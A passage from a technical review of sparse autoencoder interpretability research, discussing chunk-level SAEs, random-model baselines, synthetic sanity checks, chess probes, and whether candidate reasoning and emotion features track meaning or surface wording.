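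The method may also separate high-level from low-level features less cleanly than intended. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference between the two groups in how long their signals persisted in the model. In Gemma, the high-level features did change more smoothly from token to token, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 for the low-level features (lower is smoother). In Pythia, the high-level features changed less smoothly, scoring 0.18 against 0.11, although Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 against 0.17.

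### One set of features for a whole passage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, change the unit that the SAE reads. They average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and give the SAE only the average. A single word then makes up a small part of the input, so a feature devoted to it saves little error. If μ_A and μ_B are the averages for two neighbouring chunks of a document, the two main versions minimise:

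Mean-Chunk: ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_A)‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½ (‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖²)

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it is given, and Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both. The language model reads the two chunks separately, so neither average contains information from the other chunk. The team trained all three versions, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, on the same billion tokens, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 65,536 features.

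To count high-level features, they drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. A language model judged ten passages that strongly activated each feature, all from different documents, without knowing which SAE the feature came from. It assigned one of three levels:

- Level 0 if no reusable rule covered at least six passages
- Level 1 if a single surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, explained at least eight
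- Level 2 if one coherent concept or function was the best explanation for at least six

A feature counted as high-level only if it reached level 2 and no single surface rule would have been enough. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE.

This is the best evidence that the extraction method affects how abstract a model appears. The share of high-level features doubled even though the model, layer and training text were the same. The standard method still finds some concepts, since about one in six of its features passed. Rewarding smoothness between neighbouring tokens made no difference by this measure, which weakens the case for the Temporal SAE.

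Wang and colleagues also tested whether their SAEs had features for reasoning relations, including backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle). For each relation, they chose one feature from each SAE and fixed its detection threshold in advance. A language model then rewrote the test passages, preserving the relation but removing cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected it in fewer than 5%.

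Part of that gap comes from how the test was designed and scored. The rewriting removed the particular words that had activated the token-level features, so it targeted their weaknesses. When the team averaged the BatchTopK features over chunks and reset the thresholds, the BatchTopK backtracking feature correctly ignored 24 percentage points more of the passages that had cue words but no backtracking, but it also missed 31 points more of the original backtracking passages. Even so, Mean-Chunk's feature often detected backtracking when the word "wait" was absent, whereas features that respond to that word would be expected to fail.

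Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document. The task was to take one chunk and find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length, where the two chunks shared at most 10% of their words. The right chunk was in Cross-Chunk's top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. With so few shared words, simple word matching is an unlikely explanation. But the task is very similar to Cross-Chunk's training task, so the result is little evidence about whether it found other kinds of concepts.

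### Deeper features or topic detectors?

A method that rewards persistent activity will find persistent features, whether or not they reflect conceptual understanding. The easiest thing to predict about the next passage is its subject, and a list of typical words is often enough to identify it. A feature that responds to any of fifty medical terms would stay active through a medical article, help to predict the next passage, and have a coherent label. It could also pass Wang and colleagues' census. Their rules exclude general consistency of topic and any single surface rule, but a long list of related words is not a single rule.

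Some abstract content also appears only briefly. A feature like Sonnet's addition feature may matter for only one token, such as a function name. Training a Temporal SAE does not encourage placing such a feature among the high-level ones, and averaging over a chunk would dilute it. These methods could therefore replace a bias towards words with a bias towards topics.

Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the SAE learn how long each feature should last. In their Persistent SAE, each feature has a state h, which combines its previous state with its current activation a:

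h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from these states. The SAE learns a separate λ for each feature, and a λ near 1 means the feature changes slowly. No term in the training loss rewards slowness itself, so λ rises only if retaining the feature's past values improves the reconstruction. Most features were fast. The few slow ones had labels such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, while fast ones responded to strings like "all of".

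The slowest features identified a passage's subject almost as well as features selected using the subject labels, but their activations on individual tokens contained little information about the subject. In a text made of four sentences on different subjects, the average similarity between tokens was 0.17 within a subject and 0.14 across subjects. Only the accumulated states separated the subjects clearly, with a gap of 0.57. Adding up many weak cues can reveal a subject, much as a word count can, so these results show that the features carry context but not that any of them represents an abstract concept. When Luo and colleagues added a running average to a standard SAE after training, it did worse than learning the features and their timescales together, so simple averaging does not explain the full result.

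One control would be to train the same chunk-level SAE on averages of the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. These averages record which words occur in a chunk, but not their order or how they relate. If about a third of the resulting features still passed the census, vocabulary and averaging would be enough to explain the high-level features in Qwen. A much lower share would mean that the model's layers had added something. This control resembles the random baseline, but it keeps the learned word vectors, which may already group medical terms together.

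A second control would keep the topic fixed and remove the concept. Wang and colleagues did this for their five reasoning relations by writing passages that kept the originals' topic, people and setting but left out the reasoning. They report that Mean-Chunk's features did not activate on these passages, as pure topic detectors would have. This is good evidence that the selected features track more than topic, but the team chose them for being specific to their relations. Running the same test on a random sample of the 348 features that passed the census would show how many of them are topic detectors.

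## Do high interpretability scores show that a feature was learned?

High interpretability scores don't show that a feature was learned, because SAEs trained on language models with random weights can produce features that score about as well as those from trained models. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a label predicts where a feature is active. Many features in a random model respond to a single word, so they are easy to label even though the model has learned nothing.

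Researchers use random baselines to find out what learning adds. Randomising the language model tests whether a feature depends on the model's training. Randomising part of the SAE tests whether a good score depends on the SAE having found the right directions.

### The shuffled one-layer model

A model's activations depend both on the text and on what the model does with it, and an SAE can pick up patterns from either. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer transformer with the shuffled version, in which they had rearranged the numbers within each weight matrix. Both models contained the same numbers, so any difference between their features had to come from the arrangement that training had produced.

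Many single-token features still appeared after the shuffling, but the other features made little sense. The trained model's token-in-context features, such as the one for "the" in mathematics, therefore seem to depend on training. But people reached this conclusion by looking at the features, which is hard to do for the millions of features in larger models. Researchers usually rely on automatic scores for those models.

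### Random versions of larger models

Heap and colleagues tested whether those scores can tell trained and random models apart. They used five models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at several depths and compared each trained model with four alternatives:

- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
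- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was at step 0, before any training
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared

In the noise control, the word "trainers" has a different starting vector each time it appears, so the model gets no consistent information about which word it is.

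The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature and then did the fuzzing task, judging whether the right tokens were marked. The score was the probability that Llama ranked a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The random models scored relatively low at the smallest size, and the gap between them and the trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits the one-layer results, where auto-interpretability scores separated the trained model from the random one.

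Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where the team tried it. In Pythia 1B, the team also tested a deliberately weak SAE, with a small dictionary and only four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much less well than the standard SAE, but its features were about as easy to label, so the score did not distinguish the two.

The printed examples help explain the scores. Heap and colleagues show nine features from the random versions of Pythia 6.9B, and each is active on the same token in all three of its top examples. One feature from the step-0 model is active on "trainers", and its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". Its top examples include tennis trainers, but also simulators called task trainers and Asics trainers, which are shoes.

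The label describes people who train others, but the feature responds to the word "trainers". The label can still score well, because a judge looking for people who train others will correctly pick out that word. The test would expose the mistake only if it included passages about coaches or instructors that do not use the word.

The three examples from the trained model are not clearly more abstract. One is active on "Security", another mainly on "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", and the third on a mix of code and symbols that its label describes as punctuation and grammar. Three features are far too few to represent a dictionary, but they show why reading a few labels might not reveal the difference between the models.

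Much of the response to the first version of the paper focused on single-token features. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, one commenter points out that these features are the easiest to score because the label only has to name the token. Another would "strongly bet" that a random network's features are much worse than a trained model's, and blames the evaluation method for missing the difference. These replies explain the result, but they don't show that a high score is evidence that a feature was learned.

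### Why does a random network have readable features?

A random network can preserve the differences between words. Suppose an activation x is a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength zᵢ. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives:

Wx = W(Σ zᵢdᵢ) = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ)

The directions change, but the strengths stay the same. If one of the original directions represented "trainers", the new activation also has a direction for "trainers", and an SAE can find it. The residual stream makes this even easier, because each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

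A transformer also has steps that are not simple matrix multiplications, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network that included some of them. Even when the inputs were pure noise, the outputs were easier to describe with a few active features than the inputs were. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The team did not determine which effect matters more.

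However, sparse structure alone would not make a feature interpretable. A label can predict a feature's activity only if that activity depends on the text. The noise control breaks the link between words and activations at the input, and scores there fell almost to chance even though the model's other weights were trained. The random models keep that link because each word always starts from the same vector.

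### Measuring spread across tokens

Since the scores missed the difference between the models, Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature concentrated on a few tokens. They took the passages where a feature was most active and added up its activation on each token. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the token entropy is:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

For example, suppose a feature's activation adds up to 8 on "undefined", 4 on "failed", 2 on "missing" and 2 on "invalid". The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is:

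(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

A feature with a total of 15 on "trainers" and 1 on "Trainers" has an entropy of only about 0.34 bits.

Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, so features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, as expected when activations have no consistent relation to words.

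The most useful result is from Pythia 6.9B, where only the trained model had features with both high entropy, meaning their activity was spread over many tokens, and high scores, meaning their labels predicted that activity well. In the random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the lower its score tended to be. The noise control's features had high entropy and low scores. High entropy and a high score together are better evidence of abstraction than either alone, because a high score makes noise unlikely and high entropy rules out a feature that responds to only one token.

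High entropy and an accurate label are still not enough to show that a feature represents a concept. If the activation of Cho and colleagues' single-token feature for "follow" were spread evenly over the word's four forms, its entropy would be 2 bits, more than that of the invented feature for things going wrong. A feature for Arabic script could also have both high entropy and an accurate label. The plot shows that training produces features more complex than single words, but not how many of them respond to a meaning.

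### Can SAEs find features that are known to exist?

Even when a language model has learned something, its SAE may describe it badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They built each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

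In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every example, recovered 43%.

Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. The same bias favours features for common words in real text. Here the features had no meaning, so frequency alone was enough to produce it.

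Feature frequency cannot explain the poor recovery in the simpler version, where every feature was equally common. The same three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, counting any match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Poor recovery was not inevitable, since TopK found 99.9% of the features. But good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features.

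It is hard to know how closely this test resembles a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the test is easier because its features are active independently of one another, while real features are correlated. But the test is also more crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 14 in the main SAE they trained on a real model.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic test with correlated features, some of which can be active only when a broader feature is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present it as a minimum standard because an SAE that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on it, TopK again did best. With 100 active features, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK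 and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others.

TopK's success does not mean that the Pythia scores reflect learning, because Heap and colleagues also used TopK SAEs. Those SAEs may have described the random models accurately. If a random model's activations mainly distinguish one word from another, then single-word features describe them accurately.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. Their main tests used the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The language model was trained in every case, and only the SAE was restricted:

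- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions, but the encoder can learn when to activate each feature.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- A frozen encoder looks for random patterns, and the SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They scored these SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model wrote a label for a feature, and another used the label to predict which passages would activate it. The probing test measured how well a single feature could identify a property such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. The editing test measured whether changing features could alter one fact and leave others alone, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

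The headline results were close. A restricted SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The figures were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The fuller results for BatchTopK are:

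| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages two measures, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An SAE that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than changing nothing. At the other two sites the team tested, a later layer of Gemma and the middle of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. We can conclude little from a small gap between scores at those sites, because none of the SAEs edited facts well.

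Across the three sites, the trained SAE did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The baselines therefore do not generally "match" the trained SAE, but the gaps are smaller than one would hope if these tests measured whether an SAE had found the right features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as:

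d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned part)

The learned part of a feature's direction can point anywhere at right angles to the random starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly all concepts have directions almost at right angles to a given random start, so the SAE can learn a feature with a similarity of about 0.6 to nearly any of them. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

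Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a particular concept's direction is practically zero. This rules out a close match by luck, but training could still produce a useful partial match. When they required each feature to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, which reduces the learned part to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

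I think the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for interpretability, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. The frozen encoder did noticeably worse than the fully trained SAE, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

Even so, some features in the restricted SAEs had labels that sound abstract, such as words expressing kindness and positive traits. Gemma may still have such concepts. If its activations are similar for texts with similar meanings, even a random pattern in the encoder may respond to a group of related texts. The readable feature would then reflect something Gemma had learned, but it would not be one of the units the model uses.

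Frozen versions of TopK SAEs also stayed competitive with trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage on synthetic data does not carry over to real models. Their own argument makes that hard to establish, because if these tests cannot show that an SAE has found the true features, a good score for a frozen SAE cannot show that the trained one failed to find them. They describe the results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

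### How precise are the scores?

Noise in the tests causes some of the difficulty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a widely used set of tests five times on the same SAE. Two auto-interpretability scores had to differ by about 0.016 for one to be confident that the difference was real. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than that, but Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features in a single run, so their margin of error may be different.

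Chanin then trained four similar SAEs from three random starts each. Auto-interpretability scores did not reliably distinguish them. Scores on two other tests in the set fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Chanin checked several of the tests against synthetic data with known features, but could not check auto-interpretability this way because its labels have to describe real text.

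An SAE can also reconstruct a model's activations accurately while its features are still changing with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on far less text often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a reference feature after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. An interpretable feature from one SAE may therefore have no close counterpart in another trained on the same model.

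### A clearer test with chess

Trained and random models differ much more clearly when researchers test for facts that single tokens do not reveal. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The chess model learned from 16 million human games, without being given the rules, and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. To determine which piece is on a given square, it has to combine information from many earlier moves.

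The researchers measured how well individual features matched properties of the board, and how well they could reconstruct the board from features that had been at least 95% precise on other games. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the best results for chess:

| Activations from | Match with board properties | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, using SAE features | 0.48 | 0.85 |
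| Random model, using SAE features | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Trained model, using supervised probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers. They score nearly perfectly, which shows that the trained model's activations contain almost all the information about the board. The SAE features capture only part of this information, but far more than features from a random model do, so SAEs can find structure that depends on learning.

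Heap and colleagues doubt that this result carries over directly to language. They argue that words and many concepts are rare in text, so a method that looks for rarely active features will tend to find meaningful ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A random language model therefore has an advantage over a random chess model, because a feature for one English word already looks meaningful, while a feature for one chess move reveals little about the board.

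Even in chess, a probe can score well by relying on a simple cue instead of the fact it is meant to detect. A probe on a random model scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, a special move involving the king and a rook. Players tend to lose this right as the game goes on, so the probe can infer much of the answer from the move number and the format of the transcript. Including pieces on their starting squares also raised the board reconstruction score to 0.52 in an early layer where probes found little information about the board.

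### What this means for abstract features

The random baselines refute the inference from a high score to a deep feature, and even to a feature that training produced.

The baselines cast much less doubt on the bridge and addition features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the evidence for those features does not depend on a score. Random weights would be unlikely to produce a shared direction for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name in Greek. They would also be unlikely to produce a feature that responds to `bar` when it calls a function that adds but not when it calls one that multiplies. We still don't know how common such features are, because neither entropy nor an auto-interpretability score can be used to count them.

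A feature that is absent from a random model might also reflect the SAE's training text more than any concept the model uses. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical language model that was not trained on Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia text might find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style because the feature helps to reconstruct those activations, even though the language model had no reason to learn it. A random baseline might not catch this, because the feature could depend on things that the model did learn, such as how citations usually look. Intervening on the feature would test more directly whether the model uses it.

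## Do abstract features follow the meaning or the wording?

Features with abstract labels often follow particular wording, at least when researchers find them by comparing two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues tested hundreds of candidate "reasoning" features in open models and found none that tracked reasoning across changes of wording. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that emotion directions follow meaning in Anthropic's large commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing one digit in a prompt, which made a safe drug dose dangerous, made a direction for terror more active. But they built their directions from labelled stories, whereas Ma and colleagues studied features found by an SAE.

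To learn whether a feature follows a meaning, researchers have to separate the meaning from its usual wording. They can put a word that usually signals the concept (the cue) in a sentence where the concept is absent, or express the concept in different words. The invented sentences below do both for backtracking, in which a writer notices a mistake and changes course. The cue is "wait".

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
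|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Wait, 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is wrong. | That total can't be right, because 7 × 8 is 56. |
| No backtracking | Wait for the bus by the library. | The bus stops by the library. |

A feature for the word "wait" and a feature for backtracking would both be active on the top-left sentence and inactive on the bottom-right one. They would differ only on the other two sentences. Comparing reasoning with other text can't separate the two features, because "wait" is rare in the other text.

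### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not become active just because a text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: it stays active when a paraphrase changes the tone and vocabulary but keeps the logic.

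The final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 22 settings. Fourteen of these come from the main experiment, which tested seven model layers on two collections of written reasoning, one of hard maths problems and one of questions on many subjects. Three layers came from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 3 4B, and one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the company DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing. For comparison, the team used ordinary text from the Pile.

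They drew 1,000 texts from each collection and cut them to 64 tokens. A feature's score on a text was its highest activation at any token. They then ranked the features by how far apart their average scores were:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In each setting, the 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across settings, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. Earlier studies had used similar comparisons to identify "reasoning features".

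The ranking only tests the first criterion. Maths solutions also differ from web pages in subject, notation and how often they contain phrases like "First, I need to". In the Gemma 3 models, the two collections of reasoning shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 candidate features, although a feature for reasoning in general should rank highly with either.

### Adding the cue without the reasoning

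For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting a whole three-token phrase. They compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the method that raised its activation most.

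| Class | Increase (d) | Share of candidates in the 14 main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

In the 14 main settings, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens, counting the first three classes together. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 settings, but it comes from only these 14. In six more settings, with Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, the range was 43% to 83%. In the last two, where the features of Gemma 3 4B were ranked in other ways, 95% and 96% of the candidates responded.

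These totals include small effects and use the best of eight attempts for each feature. With 500 texts in each condition, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even over eight attempts, so the main problem is the size of the effects rather than noise. Reasoning text raised the candidates' activations by much more than 0.2, and a weak response to inserted tokens leaves most of that increase unexplained.

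Cues had a medium or large effect on 29% to 75% of candidates in the main settings, but on only 8% to 20% in the Gemma 2 models. Cues therefore explain much of what most candidates do in Gemma 3 4B, where the share was above half in every setting, but much less in Gemma 2.

The team also compared the size of the activations in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on the maths problems, the main setting where the fewest candidates responded. Inserting the tokens into ordinary text raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for the closer match between the averages.

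Inserting a word can also change what a text means. If "therefore" is added to a news story, the model may treat the next sentence as a conclusion, and a feature for drawing conclusions could reasonably become active. A response to inserted tokens shows that a feature can be active in text that contains no reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the feature detects only those tokens.

### Features spread over many tokens

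Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, features in the middle layers were less concentrated than those in early or late layers. This is one reason the team looked for reasoning features in middle and later layers.

Depending on the main setting, 30% to 78% of the candidates had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. Features with low concentration also responded to cues. A feature can be active on hundreds of different words even if any one of them is enough to activate it. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B on the maths problems, the average concentration was 40%, the lowest of any main setting, but 90 of the 100 candidates responded to inserted tokens.

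### The search for counterexamples

A feature that doesn't depend on single tokens may still respond to a longer pattern, such as a way of starting sentences. Ma and colleagues therefore had another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples for up to 20 of the context-dependent features from each setting.

Gemini received the texts and tokens that most activated a feature and proposed what the feature detects. In each round, it then wrote five texts that had the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended once three texts of each kind had counted against the feature, or after ten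 rounds.

None of the 248 features in the main settings passed. Gemini also gave the final verdict, rejecting 236 of them with high confidence. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 and the Gemma 2 models failed.

The paper shows results for one setting in Gemma 3 4B. One feature was active on the opening "First, I need to", including when Gemini continued the sentence with removing the core of an apple. Another was active on a worked problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and on a passage about filtering a colony's water supply that used words like "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". It was inactive when Gemini reworded the sticker problem as a plain explanation of the same subtraction, so this feature follows a style of writing.

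Other counterexamples are less convincing. One text supposedly without reasoning describes someone who looks up the recommended pressure for their car tyres and works out which tyre is low. Many people would call that reasoning, so the feature might follow planning in general. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original, the writer describes thinking over which areas of AI have advanced lately, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing quickly.

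The procedure is also strict, because Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes. A feature that missed one paraphrase in ten would probably produce three misses in 50 attempts. But according to an appendix, which counts 153 features instead of 248, three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, when Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind, so most of these features must have failed often.

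The paper does not report running the same search on a positive control, a feature already known to follow a meaning. One of the grammar features that work across many languages would be a good choice, since translation changes nearly all the words. Without such a control, it is hard to know how often a feature that does follow a meaning would fail.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour the cue

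Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why an SAE might find the cue instead of the reasoning. They use a simplified picture in which the activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = av₁ + bg

The direction v₁ stands for the cue and is the same in every text. The other part, g, stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how each one divides a problem into steps. It is a random mix of n other directions and has a length of about 1. The numbers a and b set the strengths of the two parts.

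The ideal dictionary in this picture has a feature for every direction, all at right angles to one another, and would rebuild h exactly without a sparsity penalty. A penalty of weight λ reduces the size of every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, so the penalty removes 0.25 from each strength. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75. If the reasoning content spreads evenly over 100 directions, each has a strength of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. These are all below 0.25, so the SAE keeps the cue and loses all of the reasoning.

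In the theorem, the strengths vary at random, so a few of them exceed 0.25. On average, the SAE then keeps 42% of the content's squared length if there are four directions, but only 0.24% if there are 100. It keeps 56% of the cue's squared length in both cases. The theorem shows that the share of content the SAE keeps shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The team proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only the k strongest features.

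The penalty equally favours any cue or concept that has one stable direction, so the theorem does not show that SAEs favour words over concepts. The theorem assumes that the cue has a stable direction and the reasoning does not, and it cannot be used to test that assumption. It also covers only how a finished dictionary represents an activation, not how a real SAE learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational.

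### Is reasoning an unusually hard case?

The assumption is more plausible for reasoning than for many other concepts. Reasoning takes place over many tokens, and solving a subtraction problem about stickers may have little in common with comparing ways to speed up a database. The Golden Gate Bridge, by contrast, is the same object in every text that mentions it. A model can detect even an error in code at one particular token. The failure to find a reasoning feature is therefore weak evidence against features for objects or for more specific situations.

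"Reasoning" may also be too broad a category for one feature. Wang and colleagues' backtracking feature, from an SAE trained on averages over whole passages, did fairly well on both halves of the test. A single feature may be able to track one step of reasoning, such as backtracking, at least when the SAE processes more than one token at a time.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to individual features chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text. They do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Information about reasoning could also be spread over many features, or take a form that no single direction can capture. In a plain-language summary on the conference website, they ask researchers to use stronger causal tests before claiming that one feature represents reasoning.

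In their own small causal test, they steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the top three features in one setting and measured its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First feature | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second feature | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third feature | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Two of the features badly damaged the answers, although the researchers call the changes minimal in their abstract. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. The results therefore reveal little about whether these features are involved in reasoning, and the researchers do not treat steering as reliable evidence on that question.

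### Nearly the same words, a different emotion

A cleaner way to separate meaning from wording is to change a prompt's meaning while keeping almost all of its words. Templeton and colleagues did this for code by changing which function `bar` called, and Sofroniew and colleagues did it for emotions.

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for an emotion such as guilt, they averaged the model's activations over the guilt stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They call the result an emotion vector. Because things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the vectors, they also removed from the vectors the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

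The researchers chose the concepts in advance and used labelled examples to find them. The study can therefore show that a model's activations contain a direction that follows a meaning, but not that an SAE, which receives no labels, would find it.

The most useful test is a prompt in which a user says they feel great and pain-free after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other, so the two prompts differ only in the first digit of the dose. The early layers showed no clear difference at that digit. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active with the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. Anthropic describes such tests as a check that the vectors respond to more than surface-level cues.

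In this test, the vector follows what the dose means for the user. It can't be following frightened language, because the prompt contains none and its cheerful words are the same in both versions. The model may have learned the link between this dose and an overdose from texts about overdoses, so the test doesn't show that it inferred the danger independently.

Several other tests point the same way:

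- Negation keeps the cue and removes the concept. In early layers, the vector for an emotion was about as active on that emotion's name in "not feeling" it as in "feeling" it. By the late layers, its activity in the negated version had dropped almost to zero.
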